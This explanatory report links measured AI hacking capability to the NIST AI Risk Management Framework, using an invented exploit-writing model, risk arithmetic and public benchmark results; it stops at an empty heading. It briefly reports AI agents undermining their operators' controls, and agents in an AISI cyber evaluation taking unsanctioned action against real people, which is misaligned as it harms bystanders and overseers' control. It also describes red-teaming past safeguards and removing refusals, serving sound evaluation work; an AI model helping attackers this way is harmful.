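# Linking the measured cyber capability of AI models to risk-management standards

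## From a model's hacking ability to an organisation's risk

An AI model's cyber capability is its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with given tools and a given budget. AI developers and government institutes measure it with evaluations, which are structured tests whose results other people can examine. The company that built the model needs the results to decide whether to release it. Banks and hospitals that may use the model also have an interest in the results, as do the authorities that oversee all of these organisations. A test score describes only the model, so these organisations need risk management to get from the score to decisions about harm to people, businesses and public services. The US government's general guide to risk management for AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary document from the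 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

### What a cyberattack consists of

A cyberattack starts with a weakness. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts weaknesses into flaws, features and user error. These are, roughly, programming mistakes, functions that work as intended but that an outsider can misuse, and mistakes by users, such as giving away a password. After finding a weakness, an attacker needs a way to use it. An exploit is code, or a specially prepared input, that does this, for instance by making a server run commands its owner never allowed. After getting into one machine, the attacker often moves through the network to the systems that matter, then steals data, locks files for ransom or shuts equipment down.

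Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet for organisations, divides a typical attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain. The council warns that an attacker with full access is much harder to detect and remove. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, advises companies to look for bottlenecks in the chain, the steps that stop most would-be attackers. A model that helps with an easy step changes little, but one that removes a bottleneck can allow people to succeed who would otherwise have failed.

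Defenders can use the same ability, because they must find a weakness before they can patch it. A working exploit also helps them by proving that a suspected flaw is real, which helps a maintainer with a long list of reports decide which to fix first. A fix protects only the organisations that have installed it, so much depends on whether defenders or attackers act faster, and a capability test cannot show this.

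### One capability, three risks

If tests show that a model can write a working exploit for a known flaw in widely used server software, that capability is what risk management calls a hazard, a source of possible harm considered apart from how likely the harm is. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) base their criticism of current practice on this distinction. They argue that AI companies set limits on their models' capabilities, which are "only the source of risk".

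Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its size. NIST defines it in nearly the same words, as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues build the estimate from four quantities, which in the simplest case one can multiply:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

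As a hypothetical example, suppose that before the model exists, 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year against the server software. Two per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That gives 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of damage a year, which is the baseline risk. Real baselines are far from zero. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43 per cent of businesses, or about 612,000, reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and the figure leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. It also reflects a world with AI, which Murray and colleagues believe is already raising the risk from cyber offence.

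Now suppose that a group with free use of the model succeeds in six per cent of its attempts. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the other means available. Here, uplift is the increase from two per cent to six.

At first the developer keeps the model inside its laboratory, where no criminal group can use it, so the damage stays at $10 million. Some risk remains, because a thief could copy the model or the model could do damage during a test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that three US agencies issued for incidents in training and evaluation. The agencies had in mind incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers, undermine their operators' controls without being instructed to.

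Next the developer sells access to the model over the internet, with safeguards. It checks who its customers are, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and watches for misuse. Each of these is a mitigation, a measure that lowers the likelihood or the size of a harm. If only 20 of the 200 groups get past them, those 20 make 100 attempts and succeed in six. The other 180 make 900 attempts and succeed in 18, at the old rate. The total is 24 successes and $12 million. Without safeguards, it would have been 60 successes and $30 million. The safeguards have removed $18 million of the $20 million that the model would have added. The other $2 million is the residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation. NIST notes that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities, and wants providers to document it.

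Finally, the developer releases the model as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numerical values that make up the trained model and run it on their own machines. Customer checks and monitoring no longer apply, users can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. All 200 groups now succeed six per cent of the time. Suppose 100 more groups, which lacked the skill before, join in and succeed at the same rate. The result is 1,500 attempts, 90 successes and $45 million.

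| Setting (all figures invented) | Attempts a year | Successes | Expected damage | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 20 | $10 million | – |
| Laboratory only, leaving out theft and accidents | 1,000 | 20 | $10 million | $0 |
| Sold with safeguards | 1,000 | 24 | $12 million | $2 million |
| Open weights | 1,500 | 90 | $45 million | $35 million |

The model can write the same exploit in the last three rows, so a test of its underlying ability would give the same result for each. Government testers often measure this underlying ability. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Such a test is good evidence about the hazard, but it can't distinguish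 a $2 million decision from a $35 million one.

The table also leaves out the defenders, who can download the open model too. If they use it to fix enough servers to halve the attackers' success rate, open release leads to 45 successful attacks and $22.5 million in losses. If the rate falls below about 1.3 per cent, losses are lower than in the baseline. An exploit-writing test does not measure that rate, so people who accept the same test results may disagree about open weights because they expect different success rates.

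Uplift has a difficulty of its own, which is the choice of comparison. Murray and colleagues compare an attacker who has the model with one who makes little or no use of AI. Amazon, in a policy that the Frontier Model Forum quotes, counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which would seem to include a rival's free model. Imagine that such a free model already brings the groups to a five per cent success rate. The new model's uplift is then four percentage points by the comparison of Murray and colleagues and one point by Amazon's. Official guidance on the matter is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is an initial public draft, which the agency opened for comment in November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of "artificial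 intelligence".)

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that an organisation or a society has decided to accept. NIST describes it as readiness to bear risk to achieve one's objectives. A developer willing to add $5 million of expected damage a year would sell the model with safeguards but would not publish the weights. A developer with the same test results but a lower tolerance would keep the model in the laboratory. The idea is awkward to apply to cyberattacks because the developer sets the tolerance, while the owners of the servers bear most of the damage.

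### NIST and the users of a voluntary standard

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, calls it a non-regulatory agency that promotes innovation by setting technical standards. It does not license AI models or punish companies that ignore its advice. A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that organisations may adopt but need not follow unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

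In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF). On the framework's web page, NIST says that more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months and that it is preparing a revised version. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and applies to every kind of AI, so a company can use it for a hiring tool as well as for a model that writes exploits. It contains no figure for acceptable risk. Where no established guidelines exist, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

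A developer can use the framework to organise its tests and to record why it released a model. An organisation that deploys somebody else's model has different needs. NIST observes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not recognise that their own use creates risks the developer did not foresee. A bank, for example, needs to know whether attackers equipped with such a model can now get into its payment systems, and what the model could access if the bank installed it there. It has little reason to repeat the exploit-writing tests.

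Banks have their own version of the framework. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes 230 controls, also optional, from a partnership led by the US Treasury. One control is to set up a process for evaluating AI technology bought from others. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how organisations in general report technology risks upwards. Each unit keeps a risk register, a running list of its risks, and the organisation combines the registers into a single profile of the whole enterprise. In the bank's register, AI-assisted intrusion would be one entry among many, and the bank would have to divide its money between that risk and others such as fraud and power cuts.

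Regulators and auditors use voluntary standards to judge other people's conduct. *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a legal commentary in Mondaq on a related NIST draft, says that regulators, auditors and plaintiffs may come to judge "reasonable" practice by that draft. Betancourt adds that customers and investors tend to trust companies that follow such guidance. No court has to share these lawyers' expectations, but they explain why companies take voluntary standards seriously. An auditor can use the AI RMF to check whether a developer set a risk tolerance and kept to it, but the framework gives no number for judging whether that tolerance is too high.

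### From test result to decision

A decision about a model's cyber capability involves testing the model, estimating the potential harm, applying a threshold, choosing mitigations and then testing again. Each step requires judgement, some more than others.

Testing a model's hacking ability requires less judgement than the steps that follow. Somebody has to choose the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, but after that the testers mostly count successes, and other testers can repeat the count. Estimating harm from that count is much less reliable. NIST cautions that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use, and that failing to measure a risk does not mean it is high or low. Because records of harm from AI are scarce, Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate a range for how much a given test score would change each quantity in the risk calculation.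 Many developers skip the estimate of harm and compare the test result directly with a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum defends this because, although limits on risk itself would be more direct, nobody can yet estimate future risks reliably enough to apply them.

A threshold turns risk tolerance into a rule that people can check. Murray and colleagues cite the example of US aviation regulators, who require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. That figure reflects a decision about how much danger the public should accept, and engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets it. Cyber thresholds are seldom so exact. Several AI companies refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what those words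 cover.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to choose mitigations, and each has drawbacks. A filter strict enough to stop most criminals will also block some defenders who would have fixed flaws. If no available measure reduces a risk to an acceptable level, NIST advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage it.

The new test has to cover the model together with its safeguards, because the earlier result described the model without them. It also has to be repeated, because attackers learn and new tools can make an old model more capable. A company that sells access to a model can respond to a bad result by tightening its filters or withdrawing the service. After an open-weight release, the company can still run the test but can't change the copies that other people hold, so its judgements about harm and risk tolerance have to be right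 before the release.

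## Where a cyber evaluation enters the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The AI RMF splits each of its four functions into categories and each category into numbered outcomes, such as MAP 1.5 or MEASURE 2.7. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 outcomes. Each describes something an organisation should have achieved, such as determining and documenting its risk tolerance, but not how to achieve it. A company can select from the outcomes, which NIST stresses are not a checklist. Once its governance is in place, it can take the other functions in any order, though NIST expects most users to start with Map and go on to Measure or Manage.

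None of the framework's 72 outcomes mentions cyber capability, so a developer has to work out which ones a hacking test is relevant to. An invented report can serve as an example.

### An invented evaluation report

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has finished training its exploit-writing model and hires an outside laboratory to test it. The laboratory receives a copy without safeguards. It gives the model 60 tasks, each on an isolated machine running real server software with a known flaw, and allows ten attempts per task. The model produces a working exploit for 33 of the 60 tasks, or 55 per cent, while the developer's previous model solved 12. The laboratory also runs the model in a cyber range, a simulated company network that nobody is defending, where a full attack takes 30 steps. The model completes the attack in one run out of ten.

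The laboratory's report lists the tasks, tools, prompts and computing budget, and gives an uncertainty range of roughly 42 to 67 per cent for the main result. It does not cover who might misuse the model, what an attack would cost or how well the safeguards work, because the developer did not commission that work.

### Govern and Map

Govern deals with the organisation more than with any one model. Under GOVERN 1.3, a developer has procedures for deciding how much risk management a system needs, based on the developer's risk tolerance. Under GOVERN 2.3, its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, and under GOVERN 4.3, it has practices that enable testing and information sharing. The laboratory's report is some evidence for GOVERN 4.3, since a company that commissions outside tests presumably has a practice of testing. It isn't evidence for any other entry in this function.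 The report still depends on Govern, because the 55 per cent figure has no effect unless someone who can delay a launch reads it.

In the Map function, an organisation describes the setting in which people will use the system. For MAP 1.1, the developer would write that it intends to sell the model over the internet to software companies that want to find flaws in their own code. NIST also wants organisations to anticipate unintended uses, which include criminal use. MAP 3.1 covers benefits, and the test result is relevant there too because defenders can also use working exploits. The developer can therefore cite the same figure under both benefits and harms.

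Under MAP 5.1, the entry for harms, the developer documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. NIST suggests drawing on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders and "other data". The named sources suit a system with a track record, such as a hiring tool that employers have used for years. A new model that writes exploits has no record of its own, so its test results would have to count as other data. Those results also cover only part of the entry. Of the four quantities in the earlier calculation (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage), they bear only on the chance of success, and only indirectly.

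MAP 5.1 also asks for an estimate of the likelihood of harm before the developer can make one with any confidence. NIST expects a developer that has finished Map to be able to make an initial decision on whether to proceed, but a confident estimate requires testing the model first. NIST's solution is to repeat the process. The developer could write a provisional entry based on its previous model, then update it when the laboratory reports its results. A company in a hurry may skip the update, in which case its estimate of harm would be based on the previous model, which solved 12 tasks, rather than the new one, which solved 33.

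The report contributes nothing to MAP 1.5, the outcome on risk tolerance, because no test of a model can determine how much risk an organisation is willing to accept.

### Measure

A cyber evaluation contributes mainly to the Measure function. Under MEASURE 1.1, the developer selects ways to measure the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. The exploit tasks and the cyber range meet the first requirement. To meet the second, the developer should record that nobody has tested the safeguards or tried the model against a defended network. MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessors who did not build the system, and the outside laboratory meets that description. The report completely fills only one entry, MEASURE 2.1, which covers the documentation of test sets, metrics and tools.

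MEASURE 2.3 is harder to satisfy because it calls for results from conditions similar to deployment. The laboratory tested a model with no safeguards, but customers will receive one that refuses some requests, so in that respect the report overstates what a criminal customer could do. It may also understate what a criminal group could do by spending months on a single target. These differences don't make the test a bad one, but MEASURE 2.3 needs a second test that uses the product itself.

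A cyber evaluation's result on raw hacking ability fits better under MEASURE 2.6, which concerns safety, than under MEASURE 2.7, which concerns security and resilience. NIST's examples of security concerns are mostly attacks on the AI system itself, such as inputs crafted to fool it, tampering with its training data, and theft of the model, whereas a test of hacking ability treats the system as the attacker's tool. The definition of safety that NIST borrows from an international standard covers danger to property as well as to life and health, and most cyberattacks damage property of some kind. MEASURE 2.7 is a good place to record whether criminals can get past the safeguards, because NIST's account of resilience extends to the abuse or misuse of a model. A developer that files every result under MEASURE 2.7 could have a well-protected model but no record of the harm it might do to other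 people.

MEASURE 2.6 is also the only outcome in which NIST compares a risk with a limit. Before deployment, the developer should have demonstrated that

residual risk ≤ risk tolerance

The laboratory's report contains neither side of this comparison. The left side requires an estimate of harm with the safeguards in place, and the right side has to come from MAP 1.5.

### Manage

In the Manage function, the developer acts on what it has learned. Under MANAGE 1.1, it determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The report provides fairly good evidence on the first question, since customers want a model that can find and exploit flaws in their software. It provides only a reason for caution on the second.

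Under MANAGE 1.2 the developer ranks its risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available. A success rate of 55 per cent is difficult to rank against a lawsuit or a power cut. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced in October a draft on enterprise risk that addresses this kind of problem. NIST wants organisations to describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. Executives could use an estimate of $2 million in added damage a year as it stands, but the success rate would first have to be converted into one of these terms.

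Under MANAGE 1.3, a developer can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. It could mitigate the risk by filtering requests, avoid it by not releasing the model, or accept it and release the model as it is. Transferring the risk is less promising. A contract can move liability from the developer to its customers, but it does little for a hospital that loses its records to a criminal group, because the hospital is not a party to the contract.

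MANAGE 1.4 also omits the hospital. It calls for the developer to document the residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", and the victim of an AI-assisted attack is usually neither. NIST does count affected communities among those who bear residual risk, so a careful developer would include the hospital. But a developer could follow the wording of MANAGE 1.4 and still leave out the hospital and other victims, who have the most to lose.

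The last outcomes in Manage cover what happens after release, including monitoring (MANAGE 4.1) and telling affected people about incidents (MANAGE 4.3). A pre-release test can only help a developer decide what to watch for. NIST is still developing its guidance on this part. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update the agency's main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction.

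| Outcome | What the developer should have | What the invented report supplies | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | A documented risk tolerance | Nothing | The whole entry |
| MAP 5.1 | Likelihood and magnitude of each impact | A sign that exploits have become easier to produce | Attackers, attempts, damage |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Metrics for the main risks, and a list of unmeasured ones | Two metrics | The list |
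| MEASURE 2.1 | Details of tests and tools | The whole entry | Nothing |
| MEASURE 2.3 | Results from conditions like deployment | Very little | A test with safeguards and defenders |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Proof that residual risk is within tolerance | Background to the risk estimate | Both sides of the comparison |
| MEASURE 2.7 | An evaluation of security and resilience | Nothing | Tests of safeguards and of protection against theft |
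| MANAGE 1.1 | A decision on whether to proceed | Evidence that the model works | The decision |
| MANAGE 1.2 | Risks in order of priority | A reason to rank this one high | A figure comparable with other risks |
| MANAGE 1.3 | A planned response | Nothing | The whole entry |
| MANAGE 1.4 | A record of residual risk | Nothing | The whole entry |

### A score without a limit

A developer could fill most of these blanks with more tests and expert estimates, but not MAP 1.5, which calls for the organisation to determine its own risk tolerance. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgement. Until someone sets a limit, a result of 55 per cent has no more consequence than a result of 5 or 95 per cent.

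In the earlier example, a developer with a tolerance of $5 million would accept $2 million of added damage a year, and a more cautious developer would not. Both would have followed the framework. A third developer could wait for the estimate and then set a tolerance of $3 million. NIST expects most users to start with the Map function, which would mean setting the tolerance before the test, but it doesn't require that order. An auditor who checked only whether each entry was complete would find nothing wrong with the third developer's file.

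NIST does set some limits on risk tolerance. It does not expect zero tolerance, because it regards eliminating all risk as unrealistic and sometimes counterproductive. It also gives three examples of when development and deployment should stop: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present. For a new model that writes exploits, the first two would usually become clear too late to affect the release. The third could apply before release, but NIST does not specify how large a risk must be to count as catastrophic.

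There is a reasonable case for not setting a numerical risk tolerance, because no single figure could suit both a hiring tool and a model that writes exploits. NIST points out that tolerance depends on the application, changes over time and can follow from law or industry norms. It tells organisations to use existing rules where they have them. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not settled how to specify a tolerance. Cyber capability was arguably such a case in 2023. Companies cite the framework as evidence of good practice, but this concession is easy to miss.

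International standards also leave organisations to set their own risk criteria. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a guide to managing risk of any kind, and NIST adapted its definition of risk from it. An organisation that follows ISO 31000 sets its criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks. ISO/IEC 23894 applies that process to AI. Both are guidance, so a company cannot be certified for following them. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures with which a company runs its AI work, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. The company still chooses its own risk criteria. A certificate would show that the invented developer had a working process for handling the laboratory's report, but not that $5 million was a sensible limit. Compared with ISO/IEC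 42001, the AI RMF lacks an outside check, but its outcomes are more specific and anyone can read them free of charge.

### Early attempts to fill in the blanks

Researchers noticed the framework's lack of detail within months of its publication. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) proposed three approaches borrowed from cybersecurity. An organisation could list the functions it must perform, as in the AI RMF, assign safety work to each stage of a model's life, or catalogue attackers' methods and prepare for each. Ee and colleagues advised developers to begin with the AI RMF because it was the most detailed starting point, but warned that a list of functions makes it hard to set priorities or check whether every threat is covered.

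Two of their observations apply directly to the invented report. They separated attacks on AI models from attacks that use AI models, the distinction that causes trouble under MEASURE 2.7, and found that the leading public catalogue of attack methods against AI covered the first kind. They also compared the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in July 2023 with the AI RMF. The companies had promised to test their models but, among other omissions, had not promised a review before deployment that depended on the results of a risk assessment.

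Ee and colleagues wanted NIST or the Frontier Model Forum to agree on the most important outcomes for developers of advanced models, and then to write a catalogue of specific measures. They based the proposed catalogue on NIST's cybersecurity catalogue, which has about 1,000 controls in 20 families. Later documents have taken up parts of the proposal, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a profile of the framework for developers of general-purpose AI. In NIST's usage, a profile adapts the framework's functions and outcomes to a particular setting, according to the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The center published the first full version in November 2023 and an update in January 2025. The profile identifies a small number of high-priority steps, including one under MAP 1.5 to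 set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. This makes the MAP 1.5 entry a condition for going ahead, where a developer might otherwise write only a general statement of good intentions. The developer still decides where to set the threshold.

NIST published its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on July 26, 2024. It names twelve risks of generative AI. One is information security, which includes lower barriers to hacking because weaknesses can be found and exploited automatically. The profile attaches suggested actions to the framework's numbered outcomes. Under GOVERN 1.3, for example, it suggests that a company set minimum thresholds as part of the decision to deploy and, before developing a highly capable model, plan how to test offensive cyber capability. This would have given the invented developer a reason to decide in advance what to do about a score of 55 per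 cent, although the profile gives no figure to use.

### NIST's draft on misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is the closest NIST has come to a manual for this situation. It comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was then NIST's AI testing centre. The draft defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. One example is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. The guidance covers only deliberate misuse, and only the risk a model adds to what already exists. It has seven objectives, and an appendix applies them to cyber misuse.

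The first objective is to identify the risk before training begins. The developer looks for evidence in models already in use with similar abilities, then writes threat profiles. Each profile names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. The institute notes that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated vulnerability discovery differently and so need separate profiles. For each profile, the developer estimates likelihood and impact, considering the number of attackers, the tools they already have and the defences they face. This is most of what MAP 5.1 lacked. In the invented case, one profile might describe a ransom gang that attacks servers without the latest fixes. The 33 exploits would then be evidence about one step in that gang's work, and the developer could ask whether that step was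 a bottleneck.

Under the second objective, the developer plans mitigations for each capability it expects, and concrete steps to take if later tests show those mitigations are inadequate. A developer that has done this before the laboratory reports its results will find it harder to adjust its standards to fit them. The third objective covers theft. If a model is safe only while outsiders cannot obtain it, the institute advises building it only once the risk of theft is low enough. This advice applies to the invented developer even if it keeps the model in the laboratory.

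Applying the fourth objective, measurement, would expose several weaknesses in the invented report. The institute accepts cheap automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but wants more expensive and precise ones if the first results are unclear or worrying. Testers should get the best performance they can out of the model and allow for attackers who could put in more effort. They should also check whether the test material overlaps with the training data. The 60 tasks used known flaws, so the model may have seen published exploits for some of them during training.

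The same objective includes red-teaming, in which skilled people try to get past the safeguards. They should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would, and should have no incentive to fail. Suppose the developer hires such a team, and in two weeks it obtains working exploits from the protected model for six of the 60 tasks. The developer now has some evidence about the product it means to sell, and can begin to fill in MEASURE 2.7 and estimate the residual risk that MEASURE 2.6 compares with its risk tolerance.

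The fifth objective covers that comparison. The developer assesses the residual risk of each way of releasing the model, and modifies or delays the release if it can't manage the risk. The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk that may appear in the real world, because attackers keep learning after a release. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. Suppose the invented developer estimates $2 million in damage and has a tolerance of $5 million. It stays within its tolerance if it assumes that real damage could be twice the estimate ($4 million), but has to hold back the release if it assumes three times ($6 million). Six successes in two weeks would be fairly weak evidence for choosing between the two multipliers.

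The sixth objective, monitoring and responding to misuse, provides evidence that laboratory testing cannot. It includes legal protection for outside researchers who test the model in good faith, and payments to those who find flaws in its safeguards. Under the seventh objective, the developer publishes its methods and results and shares verified reports of misuse with others. The institute also suggests, in the documentation for the first objective, comparing past risk assessments with the real effects of similar models. Over several releases, these comparisons could show whether a developer tends to overestimate or underestimate risk.

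Together, the seven objectives would fill every blank in the table except, again, MAP 1.5. To justify a release, the developer documents that the risk was within "the organization's risk tolerances", so the institute relies on the same number that the AI RMF leaves to the organisation. The institute also warns that performance on one task may be a poor guide to performance on a similar one, that safeguards are often brittle, and that methods for testing them are at an early stage. A developer could therefore carry out all seven objectives carefully and still misjudge the risk by a wide margin.

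### The state of the documents in late 2026

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023 and had published no revised text by mid-November 2026. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. The outcomes that matter most for a cyber evaluation concern none of these subjects, so they may change little, although NIST could renumber them. The agency has adopted the administration's new vocabulary but kept the framework's name, which is still listed as "AI Risk Management Framework" on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on September 30, 2026.

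The misuse draft has never had the standing of the AI RMF, which Congress ordered by law. The institute released the second public draft in January 2025 and cited Executive Order 14110 as part of its mandate, but President Trump revoked that order the same month. The institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Developers can still use the draft as a source of good practice.

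In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure, which should help organisations such as power companies and hospitals decide how to manage the AI they use. Its draft on enterprise risk is open for comment until December 7, 2026. NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that the agency expected to release the profile that summer.

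## What cyber evaluations measure

The invented laboratory's main results were a 55 per cent success rate on exploit tasks and one complete attack in ten runs on a cyber range. How much a risk manager can conclude from such results depends on the kind of test, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability and how often they repeated the test. Most of the detailed public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, and from NIST's testing centre, which published its results under its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US government also runs classified tests.

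### Knowledge questions and puzzles

The easiest test to run is a set of questions about computer security. According to AISI, a common method is to ask a model hundreds of questions and automatically calculate the percentage it answers correctly. A high percentage shows that the model knows a lot about security, but not that it can break into a system. An attacker also has to run tools, read error messages and change approach when something fails, which these questions don't test.

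Some cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag puzzles. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, in a small isolated system with a weakness, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. The result is the share of puzzles solved. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without seeing its source code).

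Models have improved quickly on these tasks. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that models succeeded at about half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, up from under 10 per cent two years earlier. That year, a model completed an expert-level task, which would require a person to have up to ten years of experience, for the first time. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026).

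Such percentages are comparable only within the same set of tests. Digital Watch reported that AISI's later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put that model at 71.4 per cent on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent. Comparing GPT-5.5's 71.4 per cent with Mythos Preview's earlier 73 per cent would wrongly rank Mythos Preview higher.

Puzzles also leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. The model knows a solution exists, usually needs to break only one small system, and has no reason to avoid detection. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that the narrow tasks cover only some of the abilities that matter in real attacks.

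### Exploit-development benchmarks

The invented laboratory's 60 tasks resemble ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a flaw and records which level it reaches on a scale of increasingly serious results. The lower levels include crashing the program, and the higher ones include reading and changing memory that should be out of reach. At the highest level, the model can run any code on the target.

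AISI and CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench in July 2026 to assess Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published their findings on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before its planned deadline for publishing the weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model, scored 24.4 per cent.

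Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent but reached the top rung, a working exploit, for none of the 41 flaws. It earned its whole score on the lower rungs. The leading US models reached the top rung for 20 flaws on average. A risk manager who saw only Kimi K3's score could mistake it for the share of flaws the model can exploit, so the number of complete exploits is more informative for a decision about criminal use.

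In ExploitBench, the tester gives the model the flaw, so the benchmark does not measure whether the model can find one. All 41 flaws are in one piece of software. CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into one scale of cyber capability, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A 50 per cent chance, for example, would become 91 per cent. Kimi K3's position on the scale is less certain than other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

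### Getting the most out of a model

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing budget. Testers usually express the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model with a larger budget can try more approaches before it has to stop. AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. In later work, AISI found that raising the token budget changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve.

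The same effect can change how models rank. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that XBOW, a company that tests AI models on hacking tasks, found that cheaper models can overtake the most advanced ones when users spend the savings on more attempts. A test that gives every model the same number of tokens would not show this. Criminals have limited money and may not care how many tokens it buys.

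The software around the model, known as a scaffold, also matters. Johnson describes an experiment in which Anthropic set groups of AI agents to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information found 266. The agents that shared information also used more tokens (27 million, compared with 6.5 million), which may explain some of the twelvefold increase but probably not all of it.

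To measure a model's full ability, testers also switch off its safeguards. Otherwise a refusal would count as a failure, and the score would understate what the model can do. CAISI and AISI tested the US models this way, although the public versions have their safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. The scores therefore exaggerate the difference between the products that an ordinary criminal could use, because the public US models would refuse some requests that Kimi K3 accepts.

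Internet access is another part of elicitation. AISI used to allow it to match what a capable human attacker could do. In August 2026, it disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These precautions are sensible, but a model without internet access can't look up documentation or download tools, so its results may understate what an attacker could achieve with the model.

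### Time horizons and saturation

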